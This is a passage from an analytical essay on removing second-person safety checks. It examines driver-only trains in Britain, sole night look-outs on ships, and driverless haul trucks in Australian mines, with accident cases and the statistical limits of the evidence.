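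Low rates also make the comparison uncertain. Passengers made roughly 1.5 billion journeys a year on Britain's railways in that period. If each method accounted for half of them, five years would have produced about 3.3 FWI with drivers and 5.1 with conductors. A major injury counts as a tenth of a death, so those totals could represent 33 and 51 major injuries. If the two methods were equally safe, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in sixteen.

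One death counts as much as ten of those injuries. In October 2011 a guard at James Street station in Liverpool gave the signal to start while a 16-year-old girl, who had just got off, was leaning against the train. She fell between the train and the platform and died, and a jury later convicted the guard of manslaughter. On the same rough figures, her death would account for more than half of the gap. Rail Technology Magazine's *‘No evidence’ DOO services increase passenger harm, says RSSB* (2016) reported the RSSB's statement in August 2016 that train doors had not caught and killed anyone for over 15 years. That statement did not cover her death because the doors had not caught her.

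Trains with and without guards also tend to run on different routes. Most journeys without a guard are short trips around London, while conductors work many of the trains that call at small stations elsewhere. The platforms, trains and passengers all differ, and any of these differences could affect the injury rate. Bearfield accounted for one difference by separating staffed from unstaffed platforms. The University of Huddersfield's *Driver-only trains safe as trains with driver and guard* reports that drivers were still significantly safer at staffed platforms, but only slightly safer at unstaffed ones. That split does not control for the type of train or the region.

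The best reason to distrust the comparison is that the RSSB's own figures showed more harm from assaults on trains with conductors than on trains without. In its 2018 report on driver-controlled operation, quoted by Railway Technology, the RSSB rejected the idea that conductors were the cause: "it is not tenable that the presence of a conductor has a detrimental effect". It suggested instead that regions differ, or that passengers report more assaults when there is a conductor to report them to. Both explanations are sensible, but if regional differences can produce a false result for assaults, they can do the same for injuries at the doors. The RSSB's report nevertheless concluded that driver dispatch was "unquestionably safe according to all criteria".

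The choice of exposure measure matters nearly as much. Train-company figures in Calder's *Driver-only operation* show that by early 2026 driver-only operation was normal on 45% of trains, which carried 55% of passengers, so these trains are fuller than the others. Suppose the same shares held in 2010–15, which is a rough assumption. Counting harm per train instead of per journey would then change the figures from 0.87 for driver-only trains and 1.35 for the others to about 1.06 and 1.10, almost eliminating the drivers' advantage. Harm per journey is the better measure of the risk to a passenger, while harm per train better reflects how well somebody performs each check.

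The RMT's preferred statistic has the same weakness. Of ten investigations since 2011 into accidents between trains and platforms, eight concerned driver-only trains. If those trains made up 30% of the exposure, chance would produce eight or more of the ten about once in 600 times. If they made up 55%, it would do so about once in ten. The union's list also appears to be broader than RAIB's count, which has eight dispatch accidents, only four of them on trains dispatched by the driver. RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, said that eight accidents were too few to compare the methods, but that he had found no evidence that driver-only trains could not depart safely.

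Bearfield wrote in 2017 that any difference was too small to estimate, and the data support him. Mark Phillips, the RSSB's chief executive, went further in Green Signals' *Exclusive interview with Mark Phillips, CEO, Rail Safety and Standards Board RSSB*. He called dispatch by the driver safer than dispatch by a conductor or platform staff, which the data do not support. The data also do not amount to a non-inferiority trial, because nobody had fixed a margin in advance. These limits matter outside Britain too, because the FRA later had to decide what foreign experience could prove about American crews.

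### Two drivers at West Wickham

Individual accidents show how checks fail, though they don't establish which method is safer. On 10 April 2015 a 27-year-old woman got off a train at West Wickham in south London with a backpack over one shoulder. The doors closed on the backpack, opened slightly, and closed again on one of its thin straps. The train dragged her until she fell into the gap beside the platform, and she suffered life-changing injuries.

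The train was a driver-only service, but the cab held two drivers, a trainee at the controls and an instructor. RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged under a train at West Wickham* (2016) found that two of the five platform monitors had shown the passenger for about nine seconds before the train moved, but neither driver noticed her.

RAIB could not say why the trainee missed her. He had applied power two seconds after a lamp showed that the doors were closed. Drivers on five similar services also took about two seconds or less at roughly half of all stops. The pair had already made about 75 departures that day without incident, the train was nearly empty, and nobody was waiting to board.

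The instructor's miss is easier to understand. He sat on the far side of the cab, where he could see only part of one relevant screen, and the trainee partly blocked the window. By his account, he would have asked whether all was clear and the trainee would have said yes. He had judged the trainee competent to decide this on a quiet platform. His check therefore relied mostly on the trainee's own answer, which is close to complete dependence.

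The doors had a design fault that neither their owner nor the operator knew about. If a passenger pressed the button during a period of less than a second just after the driver began closing the doors, they would open and then start closing again about a second later. After RAIB issued a warning, the industry found 21 other types of train whose doors passengers could still open for a short time after the crew had started closing them.

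RAIB recommended that owners and operators correct any doors with this fault. It also wanted staff to watch the doors while they closed as well as afterwards. It had made a similar recommendation after an accident at Brentwood in January 2011, when a driver pulled away with a passenger in the gap between the train and the platform. Stewart (2020), in *Passenger trapped and dragged under a train at West Wickham*, told RAIB that ORR had recorded the West Wickham recommendation as implemented in May 2020, more than nine years after the Brentwood accident.

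### An accident that staff thought impossible

Three months after West Wickham, a passenger at Hayes & Harlington in west London put her hand between closing doors, expecting them to reopen. The train dragged her for about 19 metres, injuring her head, hand and back. The monitors would have shown her close to the train for eight or nine seconds.

The train had an interlock, a circuit that prevents the driver from applying power while something obstructs the doors. The operator tested it with an object 25 millimetres thick, and the woman's hand was thinner, so the doors passed every test after the accident. The driver had believed that the interlock would detect a hand. According to RAIB (2016), this belief might have made him less vigilant or persuaded him that the woman was free. He also had a record of lapses going back to 2011 and had been texting while driving earlier in the journey.

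Other staff shared the driver's belief. When the woman reported the accident, the member of station staff and a colleague in the control room doubted that it could have occurred, and they classed it as minor. As a result, nobody tested the doors straight away or saved the train's data recording, and RAIB did not hear of the accident for a month. When a driver has seen nothing and cannot confirm a passenger's report, the accident enters the statistics only if somebody believes the passenger.

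French later told MPs that the accident reflected a loss of corporate memory about the final safety check. Gary Cooper, of the train companies' Rail Delivery Group, recalled briefing staff in 1990 about passengers trapped in doors. RAIB recommended research into deterring people from obstructing doors and a review of fitting more sensitive door edges to these trains. Smith's *RAIB report into passenger trapped in train door* describes how a train at Wood Street in north-east London started in January 2022 with a passenger caught in its doors, who had to run alongside. In its account of Wood Street, RAIB repeated that a hand caught in the doors may not prevent the interlock from completing.

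Guards and platform staff make the same mistake. The conductor at Newcastle had skipped the check. At King's Cross in 2011, a dispatcher signalled a train to leave without fully checking its doors, and the train dragged a passenger about 20 metres by the hand. RAIB's advice after Hayes & Harlington therefore applied to everybody who dispatches trains. RSSB later found that operators had developed inconsistent procedures for drivers, even at stations they shared. It wrote a good practice guide, which its *Research helps make train dispatch safer and more efficient* describes.

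A guard can make more difference once the train is moving. The conductor at Bushey was close enough to hear the passenger shouting. At West Wickham a man on the platform waved for attention, but the drivers learned what had happened only at the next station. At Jarrow, on the Tyne and Wear Metro, a passenger inside the train freed somebody in 2012 by pulling the emergency door release. ORR's sixth principle suggests an alarm beside the doors that people on the platform could use, which would directly replace this part of the guard's job.

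### Alone with 450 passengers

On the evening of 7 November 2017, a faulty component stopped a London Overground train about 30 metres short of Peckham Rye station. The train carried about 450 passengers, and the driver was the only member of staff aboard. He spoke by radio to a controller, technicians and the signaller while the passengers grew restless.

The controller's screen showed the train at the station because it was occupying the section of track that included the platform. Control staff therefore gave the driver instructions that made sense only for a train at a platform. He began letting passengers out through the cab door. They climbed down vertical steps in the dark, very close to a rail carrying 750 volts, and walked along the track. About 80 had left before a manager at the station found out and stopped the evacuation. Nobody was hurt, and the driver got the train moving almost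 an hour after it had stopped.

RAIB's *Detrainment of passengers onto electrically live track near Peckham Rye station* (2018) named stress and task overload among the causes. A guard could have calmed the passengers and let the driver concentrate on the radio. But a member of the station's staff was helping people along the track, and a second person could not protect them without knowing that the rail was live. RAIB made three recommendations to the operator and to Network Rail, which owns the track. They aimed to improve the handling of train failures and did not include adding a guard.

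The unions had other examples in which a trained guard did help. In September 2016 a train hit a landslip near Watford and derailed. Mick Cash, then the RMT's general secretary, read MPs an account by its guard, who put clips on the track to protect the line and told passengers who had released a door to stay aboard. Earlier in the hearing Merriman had credited the driver, who was trapped in the cab but pressed a button that stopped other trains in the area. The guard's clips partly duplicated the driver's button, but nobody else could have kept the passengers off the track.

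Whelan described a driver who climbed down in the rain to inspect a fallen overhead wire and received an electric shock. He said the driver would have died if the train had not had a guard. An RMT dossier, *The safety-critical role of the guard*, includes a 2012 level crossing crash after which the conductor told the driver that fuel was leaking. Such cases show what guards can do, but estimating how often they change the outcome would also require counting the emergencies that drivers handled alone and those in which a guard was no help.

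Bearfield told the MPs that he knew of no accident investigation that had recommended bringing guards back. This is limited evidence for the operators' position, because investigators usually recommend changes to equipment or training and might not propose a new employee on every train even if one would have helped.

### Disabled passengers and harassment

At the same hearing, Graham Stringer MP asked whether a disabled passenger in a crash would be as safe with only a driver aboard. Paul Plummer of the Rail Delivery Group said this was a separate question from who closes the doors. Bearfield said the proper test was whether having a second person was reasonably practicable, and eventually said the difference would probably be negligible in many accidents. Merriman thought passengers would depend on the emergency services either way.

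Plummer's distinction is correct, but it means that the argument that driver dispatch is safe does not apply to trains with no second person. The argument also leaves out everyday travel. A passenger who needs a ramp at an unstaffed station may be unable to board if the train has no second person to put it down. The RMT calls this discrimination. Injury rates do not measure this problem, because a passenger left on the platform has not been hurt.

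Harassment is also hard to measure, in this case because guards may increase the number of reports. The campaigner Beth Granter, whose petition for keeping guards drew nearly 99,000 signatures, gave Railway Technology two examples from trains to Brighton. On one with no guard, a man secretly photographed a young woman's legs, and by the time Granter could report it, the police said it was too late. On the other, a guard stopped a drunk man from harassing a woman and made sure he left her alone afterwards. The RSSB concluded from its figures that guards have little effect on assaults, but it also suspected that guards lead to more reports, so those figures cannot show whether guards reduce the number of assaults.

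### The supervisors who were not there

The RMT's deeper fear was that Southern would soon remove a person who had no essential duties. A Southern spokesperson denied this in SHP's *Southern rail*: "We are not taking anyone off our trains." In November 2017 Aslef settled for a 28.5% pay rise over five years and a second safety-trained person on every train the deal covered, "except in exceptional circumstances". The RMT called the deal shoddy.

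Cash had told MPs a year earlier that Southern expected 0.6% of trains to run without a supervisor, which he put at about five a week. By April 2019, according to Railway Technology, about 15,000 Southern services had reportedly run without a second person since the change in 2017. That is about 25 times the roughly 600 that five a week would have produced. The total may include strike days, however, and the rate can't be calculated without the number of services that should have had a supervisor.

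Cash also said that supervisors trained for four weeks, compared with up to six months for guards, and did not learn to work safely on the track. He described a train at Crawley whose door-monitoring equipment had failed. A manager told the supervisor to act as guard, which was possible only because the supervisor used to be one. As former guards leave, the company loses that fallback, much as American railroads lost theirs when they scrapped their cabooses.

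Driver-only operation and the dispute over it are both still spreading. Calder reports that the RMT has threatened industrial action against Chiltern Railways, which plans to run trains between Oxford and Milton Keynes with only a driver. Whelan said the drivers who work this way hate it and feel it is unsafe. The RMT's current leader, Eddie Dempsey, points to the mass stabbing on a train near Huntingdon on 1 November 2025, when the guard and other crew quickly raised the alarm.

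Calder also writes that Southern's longer-distance trains always have a supervisor, which describes the staffing plan rather than a guarantee. ORR says in its current guidance that a driver-controlled train can run with only its driver if the rostered second person is unavailable, provided the route has passed an assessment for driver-only operation. This condition does not limit how often the second person may be missing.

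The line between Brighton and Gatwick Airport offers a better comparison than the national statistics. Thameslink trains with only a driver serve the same stations there as Southern trains with a supervisor, and the same company runs both. Comparing them would remove most of the differences in platforms and region. A second comparison, of Southern trains with and without their supervisor, would use the same rolling stock. Both comparisons would need a log of which staff were aboard each train, like the record of cabooses that Canada required in 1987. They would also need data on events more common than deaths, such as how often wheelchair users are unable to board or how long it takes to help a passenger who falls ill.

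## The night look-out on ships, 1991–2026

British train companies removed guards one route at a time, with no trial comparing trains with and without them. Shipping regulators allowed a trial of sailing without the night look-out, then refused to permit the change. The look-out, usually an ordinary member of the deck crew, stands on the bridge beside the officer of the watch (the officer navigating the ship at that hour). The law still requires a look-out after dark, but many ships don't have one on the bridge.

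### The watch rule

International collision rules require every ship to keep a proper look-out at all times by sight, hearing and any other suitable means, such as radar. The STCW Convention, a separate treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, governs how many people must keep that look-out.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that oversees these treaties, allows the officer to be the sole look-out in daylight under certain conditions. Somebody must assess the situation each time and establish "without doubt" that it is safe, taking account of the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby hazards. Help must also be close enough to reach the bridge at once. A person who is steering does not count as a look-out, except on small vessels with a clear view all round. After dark, the officer needs a second person, however calm and empty the sea is.

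Radar can miss a small wooden or plastic boat whose lights a look-out can easily see, so a look-out's errors are fairly independent of the radar's. The look-out can also take the wheel. One shipping company's procedure, *Extracts from SMS, Chapter 14*, calls it highly dangerous for an officer whose ship is on autopilot to be left without help and have to stop looking out to take emergency action. A look-out can notice if the officer has fallen asleep.

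### Thirty ships

In 1991 the IMO issued guidelines, known as MSC/Circ.566, for trials in which the officer would be the sole look-out at night. Shipbuilders were then designing bridges for one person. These bridges typically had a single workstation with a wide view, radar that tracked other ships and warned of close approaches, and an alarm that the officer had to acknowledge at intervals. Another officer stayed on call.

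The IMO dropped the trials of a lone officer on night watch under pressure from several member states and revived them a year later, with a deadline of the end of 1997, according to MarineLink's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues*. Governments would then consider changing the treaty. The trade publication AJOT reports that about thirty ships took part in the early trials. The results suggested that the ships met an equivalence standard, meaning that one officer alone was no more likely to cause an accident or pollution than the usual night watch.

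Thirty ships are too few to show from accidents alone whether the new arrangement is as safe as having a look-out. Suppose, using invented figures, that each ship ran for two years (60 ship-years in total) and that ships with a look-out collide or run aground once in 100 ship-years. We would then expect 0.6 accidents if the new arrangement were equally safe and 1.2 if it were twice as dangerous. The chance of seeing no accidents would be 55% in the first case and 30% in the second, so seeing none would hardly distinguish them. By the rule of three, it would exclude only rates above one accident in 20 ship-years.

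A trial of this size could still have measured other things well, such as an officer's workload or how far away they detected another vessel. Those results would show whether an alert officer on a modern bridge can do the job on an ordinary night, but they would be much weaker evidence about nights when the officer is exhausted or ill.

### The decision of 1998

In 1998 the IMO issued a circular, MSC/Circ.867, asking governments to stop the trials. Some administrations were convinced that a sole look-out at night was at least as safe as having a second person, but most remained concerned, and the practice ended.

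The majority had good reasons to be cautious. Ships in a trial have owners who volunteered, well-equipped bridges and crews who know that somebody will read the results. A change to the treaty would also have applied to old coasters with tired crews. A government could set conditions on equipment and rest, but a port inspector who boards in the morning can't see who was on the bridge at 3 a.m., so a flat rule is easier to enforce. Owners might also have cut the post altogether, leaving nobody to call when the weather worsened.

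The minority's best argument is that the trials were the only direct evidence anyone had, and they favoured the change. If thirty ships were too few, the obvious response was a larger trial. Instead, the IMO stopped the trials as well as the practice, so shipowners still had to prove their case but could no longer collect the evidence to do so. It did not say what result would have been good enough. The IMO also compared a sole look-out with the watch the rules describe, in which a rested look-out attends to nothing else, although the watch ships actually keep is often different.

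Both sides have a point, but they are arguing about separate decisions. Although the evidence was too thin to justify changing the rule for every ship, that is no reason to forbid further trials unless the trials were putting people in danger.

### The Cita

The wreck of the container ship *Cita* during those years seemed to show such a danger. The ship ran onto rocks at St Mary's in the Isles of Scilly, off south-west England, in the early hours of 26 March 1997, while the officer on watch was asleep. The crew survived, but the ship was lost.

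Three years later Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) strongly advised ships in UK waters not to use a sole look-out at night. Its notice, *Look-out During Periods of Darkness and Restricted Visibility* (May 2000), cited the recent loss of a container ship with her cargo, and the oil pollution that followed. The description fits the *Cita*, but the notice does not name the ship or mention the IMO trials, so it does not show whether she was taking part in one.

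Whether the *Cita* was in the trials matters less than it seems. If she was, a trial of equally safe ships would still have had a 45% chance of at least one collision or grounding on the invented figures above, although few of those would sink a ship. If she was not, her loss is evidence about lone officers in ordinary service, without the safeguards that a trial should impose. The MCA's position hardened, and its later guidance called it "dangerous and irresponsible" for an officer to act as sole look-out in darkness or restricted visibility.

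### The look-out disappears anyway

In 2004 the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), the British body that investigates accidents at sea, published a study of bridge watchkeeping. It covered 66 collisions, groundings and near misses from the previous ten years. A third of the accidents at night involved an officer alone on the bridge, although the rules normally required a second person. A third of the groundings involved a fatigued officer alone on the bridge at night.

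Many of these ships were small traders with only two people qualified to take a watch, the master and a mate, who relieved each other every six hours, day and night. MAIB wanted larger ships to carry at least a master and two watchkeeping officers. A third watchkeeper would give the others more time to sleep, whereas enforcing the look-out rule would give a tired officer somebody to wake him. A ship with a very small crew may have neither a third watchkeeper nor a look-out.

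The next count appeared in MAIB's November 2023 safety flyer, *Circumvention of navigational safeguards*. Since June 2009 the branch had completed 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts (such as a ship striking a fixed object). Twenty of them involved a sole watchkeeper at night or in restricted visibility, a disabled bridge alarm, or both.

The reasons were mostly about labour. Ships carried the minimum crew or close to it, which was too few people for all the work on board, and day-to-day maintenance took priority over posting a look-out. A sailor who kept watch from midnight to four could not also do a full day of maintenance. Crews did not see what a look-out added to the bridge team. Some falsified the logbook, the watch schedule or the records of hours of rest to avoid penalties from their company or from port inspectors.

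It is tempting to read 20 out of 81 as proof that lone watches are dangerous, but the count gives no accident rate. That would need the number of hours that ships sail at night with and without a look-out. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the accidents happened at night and that half of those ships had a sole watchkeeper. The relative risk then depends entirely on how common lone watches are:

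| Share of night hours with a sole watchkeeper | Accident rate compared with watches that have a look-out |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times as high |
| 25% | 3 times as high |
| 50% | The same |
| 75% | One-third as high |

Nobody can fill in the left-hand column from ships' logs, because crews who break the rule have a reason to falsify them. MAIB also chooses which accidents to investigate, and its total of 20 counts missing look-outs and disabled alarms together. A ship whose crew has a poor attitude to one safeguard may be badly run in other ways too, and the flyer mentions alcohol and fatigue.

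The count does show that the written rule is a poor guide to who is on the bridge. In an accident from the same period, the British cargo ship *Scot Carrier* and the Danish barge *Karin Høj* collided in the Baltic before dawn on 13 December 2021, each with only one person on the bridge. The barge capsized and both of its crew died. A look-out on either vessel might have seen the other in time, so each ship's look-out is partly a backup for the other's. An owner who saves money by doing without a look-out shifts some of the risk onto people on other ships.

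### An alarm in place of a person

The bridge alarm, formally the bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS), is supposed to deal with an officer who falls asleep or collapses. The IMO adopted a requirement for ships to carry one in June 2009, and ships had to comply in stages between 2011 and 2014. Some of MAIB's 81 investigations therefore date from years when many ships did not yet need one.

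If the alarm detects no sign of activity for a set time, between 3 and 12 minutes, a light flashes on the bridge. Fifteen seconds later a buzzer sounds. If the officer still does not respond, an alarm goes off 15 seconds after that in the cabin of the master or another officer, and a later stage can call more of the crew. On the longest setting, a ship doing 16 knots covers about 3.3 nautical miles (6 km) before the alarm alerts anyone else. That is soon enough in mid-ocean, but it may be too late in a fjord or a shipping lane.

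The alarm replaces only one of the look-out's functions, and only indirectly. It detects activity, much as the dead-man's pedal on American locomotives detected the weight of a leg. An officer who is awake but absorbed in a phone or a chart can keep resetting it without looking out of the window.

Crews also switch the alarm off. According to MAIB, they see it as an unnecessary nuisance, understandably. On many older ships the alarm is a separate unit that somebody has to reset by hand, so an alert officer must stop what he is doing every few minutes to prove that he is awake. On nearly every watch, he gets no benefit from doing so. The alarm helps only when an officer is about to fall asleep, which he rarely realises.

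Ships often keep the key or code for the watch alarm on the bridge, where the officer it is meant to check can use it to turn the alarm off. If the ship's voyage data recorder does not log whether the alarm was on, an inspector or company auditor cannot find out afterwards. The problem predates the requirement to carry an alarm. The MCA's notice of 2000 describes a chief mate who was jailed for 12 months for failing to keep a safe watch after he got drunk and disabled the watch alarm. His ship had run aground, causing £100,000 of damage.

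MAIB contrasts the hand-reset units with alarms that reset automatically when the officer uses the bridge equipment or moves about. The automatic alarms are less irritating, so crews have less reason to disable them. But a sensor that responds to any movement might reset the alarm when a sleeping officer shifts in his chair. Moving the key to the master's cabin and recording the alarm's status don't have this drawback.

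### Solong and NCL Salten

Two accidents in 2025 happened in daylight, when the rules sometimes allow an officer to be alone.

On the morning of 10 March the container ship *Solong* hit the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker carrying jet fuel, which was anchored off the Humber estuary in eastern England. Both ships caught fire. One of the *Solong*'s crew, Mark Angelo Pernia, was never found. MAIB's interim report said that the *Solong*'s master had been alone on watch since about seven o'clock, that visibility was patchy, and that neither ship had a dedicated look-out on the bridge. The daylight exception lets an officer keep watch alone only after establishing without doubt that it is safe, which is hard to do in patchy fog near an anchorage.

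In February 2026 a London jury convicted the master, Vladimir Motin, of gross negligence manslaughter, and he was sentenced to six years in prison. Motin had told the court that he tried to take the ship off autopilot and pressed the wrong button. If so, an alarm that detects inactivity would not have sounded, because he was active. A second person might have noticed that the ship was not turning, or asked much earlier what the master planned to do about the tanker ahead.

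At about five in the morning on 22 May, the 135-metre container ship *NCL Salten* ran aground beside the Trondheim Fjord in Norway, a few metres from a house whose owner was asleep inside. Nobody was hurt. The second officer, who was alone on watch, told police that he had fallen asleep, and they charged him with negligent navigation. The sun rises before four there in late May, so the rule requiring a second person on watch in darkness no longer applied, even though an officer may be least alert at the end of a night watch.

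A look-out who was awake would almost certainly have prevented the Norwegian grounding. It is less clear that one would have made the difference on the *Solong*, because a junior sailor may hesitate to question the master. At Helena in 1989, even an experienced engineer kept quiet about a plan he disagreed with.

### The proposal to reopen the trials

In March 2023 the Netherlands, Germany and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, asked the IMO to revoke the circulars that block new trials. They argued that new detection technology "may possibly surpass human detection capabilities", AJOT reports. Thermal cameras existed in 1998, but software that automatically detects vessels in their images is newer. The proposers also feared the ban would delay trials of autonomous ships. Liberia, which has one of the world's largest fleets under its flag, later submitted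 a paper in support.

Niels van de Minkelis of the Dutch shipowners' association also argued that if equipment took over at night, the look-out would be free for daytime duties, which would reduce everybody's stress. This is plausible, given how often maintenance already takes up the look-out's time, but it assumes that owners would keep that person in the crew.

Juha Rokka, the head of Groke Technologies, a Finnish company that sells such equipment, went further and said that modern technology had disproved the old concerns. But Rokka also called for further studies and trials, which suggests that the concerns had not been fully disproved. Better detection would strengthen the case for replacing only one of the look-out's functions. A camera cannot take the wheel, and if the officer is asleep, spotting an unlit boat at five miles does not help unless the camera can wake somebody.

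The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee passed the papers to its sub-committee on training and watchkeeping, to consider as a priority in February 2025. According to DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)* (2025), the sub-committee agreed that STCW regulation I/13, which sets out how to conduct trials, would also apply to trials of autonomous ships. *Report on HTW-11* (2025), by Bisen, an Indian official at the meeting, records that the sub-committee also considered flexibility in watchkeeping on such ships. Neither account mentions a decision to revoke the circulars, nor does the IMO's own summary, *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping, 11th session (HTW 11)* (2025).

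Progress since then has been slow. The sub-committee continued a general review of the STCW Convention in February 2026, but the account of that review in IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) records no decision on sole look-outs. In May the parent committee adopted a code for autonomous ships. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) lists no approved circular on sole look-outs at night. This suggests that the restriction still stands on ordinary ships, though the committee can revoke an old circular without issuing a new one. Lloyd's Register's *HTW 12 Summary Report* says the treaty review should finish in 2029. It also describes new work on fatigue and hours of rest, which may help tired officers more than either side's proposal.

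Regulation I/13 would make a new trial of sole look-outs difficult. A government may authorise a trial only if it is satisfied that the trial will be at least as safe as following the normal rules, which is much of what the trial is meant to test. The government must also give the IMO six months' notice, and its ships must suspend the trial in the waters of any coastal state that objects.

A ship could avoid this circularity by keeping its look-out on the bridge and recording when the look-out, the officer and the new equipment each detected every vessel. The cases in which only the look-out saw a vessel in time would give a marginal catch rate for detection, and the ship would still have the protection the rules require. The risk of officers falling asleep would need a separate test, ideally on small coasters where two people share all the watches, because those ships are the most likely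 to be without a look-out already.

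## Driverless haul trucks and ore trains in Australia, 2008–2026

Mining companies in Western Australia could take the drivers out of their trucks more easily than shipowners could sail without a night look-out. The mining companies controlled the roads, chose who could use them and dealt mainly with one state regulator, while shipowners had to persuade an international organisation. The first commercial fleets of driverless trucks started work in Chile and Australia in 2008, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study for the American institute for occupational safety. By 2022 about 1,070 driverless trucks were running worldwide, 706 of them in Australia.

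A haul truck carries ore or waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump, and can weigh 400 tonnes. Its driver operated it alone, so was not a second person in the way a guard or a look-out is. But the driver also checked other people's work and the state of the mine, including whether the road was fit to use, a junction was clear, or anybody was standing behind the truck. Once automation took over the steering, the mines needed another way to make these checks.

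### How a driverless truck works

The mine surveys its roads, dumps and loading areas to build a digital map. The control system uses the map to assign each truck a path, and reserves one stretch of road for it at a time so that two driverless trucks should never meet head-on. The truck follows its path by satellite positioning and detects obstacles with sensors such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It brakes if something is in the way or it loses contact with the control system.

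Many people still work around the trucks. Excavators, bulldozers, graders and water carts usually have drivers. These vehicles broadcast their position and have a screen that shows where the trucks are going. The control system draws a protective zone around each vehicle, and a truck stops if its path would cross one. A vehicle without this equipment may enter the trucks' operating area only behind an escort that has it. Controllers at the mine or in Perth watch the fleet, deal with faults and can override a truck's instructions.

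### What Western Australia required

Before 2015 the state relied on general mining law. According to the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Guide to submission of a project management plan (PMP)*, a company had to submit a project management plan and get written approval from the State Mining Engineer before mining began. Once mining began, the employer had a general duty to keep workers safe. The approval rule applied to starting or restarting a mine, so it did not clearly cover a working mine that replaced its trucks with driverless ones.

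In September 2015 the Western Australian government approved what it called the world's first code of practice for driverless mining, written jointly by mine operators, manufacturers and officials. The code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), applies an equivalence standard even when the trucks lose contact with the control system.

In the code, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company opening a new mine with driverless trucks must submit a plan that covers them, while a company adding the trucks to an existing mine should submit an addendum to its plan. Either document should contain a detailed risk assessment and explain the system's limitations, how it fails, how the company will test it and what happens in an emergency.

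Western Australia therefore combined all three approaches. The State Mining Engineer approved the plan for a new mine, and the company assessed the risks and reported certain incidents to the regulator. For example, it had to report a truck that failed to stop on command, but not one that failed to start. The code did not create a separate licence for the truck system. It also gave no figure for equivalence, such as a maximum number of collisions per million truck-hours, so nobody could say what result would fail the standard.

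It also excluded remote operations centres, although the controllers there had taken over some of the drivers' checks.

Peter O'Loughlin, a senior state mines inspector, defended risk-based regulation in *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* (Australia's Mining Monthly), arguing that it lets the technology keep developing. He has a point, because detailed rules written in 2008 would have described equipment that manufacturers have since improved. The state said it was reviewing the code to match its newer safety law, but in February 2025 the regulator, WorkSafe WA, still described the 2015 version and cited the 1994 Act on its page *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*.

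The code advised companies to start with a small, simple operation and build up. Some companies put a "check driver" in the cab while they calibrated a truck. In June 2014 a check driver apparently switched a truck to manual by accident, and 15 seconds later it ran up the bank of earth beside the road. The check driver was kept aboard for safety but introduced an error, as did the guards who gave the starting bells against a red signal.

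### A junction that drivers could not see

On a night shift in August 2014, a controller at BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine sent a driverless truck to an excavator. To line up with the bucket, the truck had to turn right at a junction and drive round a loop. Staff had released both for use in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked the junction on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. The truck turned across its path at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The water cart's driver tried to get clear, but the vehicles collided and the driver had minor injuries.

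The cart had a screen showing the truck's path, but the cart's driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The regulator also blamed poor management of changes to the roads in the control system. Before automation, a truck driver at an unmarked junction would have had to look for the turning and might have noticed the cart's headlights. Manufacturers later added software that predicts where other vehicles are heading, so a truck can slow earlier.

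Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the state's published summaries of incidents from January 2010 to May 2021 and found 53 that involved driverless trucks. In the most common kind, with 18 cases, a staffed vehicle got into a driverless truck's path and made it brake. Seven of those 18 ended in a collision.

Several of the drivers had been using the screen that was meant to protect them. One saw the truck on it and decided there was enough room. Another misread the truck's position while a floodlight shone through the windscreen. A third was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats instead of the road.

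In another case, the driver of a light vehicle kept going through a junction and passed less than 10 metres in front of a turning truck, which had braked. Haight and Burgess-Limerick doubted that anyone could fail to see a haul truck at that distance, and suspected that the driver trusted it to stop. Such trust could be fatal on a wet road, and would be an example of what Sagan called overcompensation.

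These counts partly reflect Australia's good record-keeping. Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incidents around the world but could get detailed descriptions only from Australian regulators. American records of 91,957 mining incidents between 2010 and 2020 included none involving automated mining equipment.

### Restarting after a lost signal

In three incidents a loss of communications stopped driverless trucks, as intended. The danger came when the trucks started again.

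At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, a reversing driverless truck lost its wireless connection and stopped. When the connection returned, the truck's lidar reportedly detected a parked truck behind it. The truck stayed where it was at first, but then reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive said that the driverless system had not failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick replied that there had clearly been some kind of error, and that the result could have been very different if somebody had been in a light vehicle behind the truck.

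In December 2019 a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed at another pit, and some vehicles lost contact. Two trucks near them were still connected but stopped because the control system was holding them outside those vehicles' protective zones. Staff sent two workers to drive the two trucks away by hand and, believing that every truck in the area had lost contact, ordered other vehicles there to be switched off.

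When somebody switched off the last vehicle, its protective zone disappeared, and the trucks resumed following their previous instructions. They sounded their horns twice and drove forward while the workers were boarding. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped out of the way.

*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mining department (DMIRS), lists several causes. The workers had not noticed the lights showing that the trucks were only paused, and earlier communication faults may have made them less wary. Staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls. The trucks could not detect a person about to climb aboard. Every part of the system had worked as designed, so a risk assessment that considered only broken parts would have missed the hazard.

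The third incident was at Goonyella, a coal mine in Queensland. After a loss of communications, an excavator operator lowered the bucket and left the cab. The connection came back while the operator was returning, and a truck that had been waiting to be loaded reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt.

Jacques le Roux, Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, said the equipment had no defects and that mine operators must develop effective procedures for their own sites. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union wanted the law to change and said no vehicle should be operating when a mine worker is on the ground in the area. Hill's rule would stop production more often, but workers could follow it without knowing why a truck had stopped. In the December 2019 incident, the workers and the people directing them had misunderstood why the truck had stopped.

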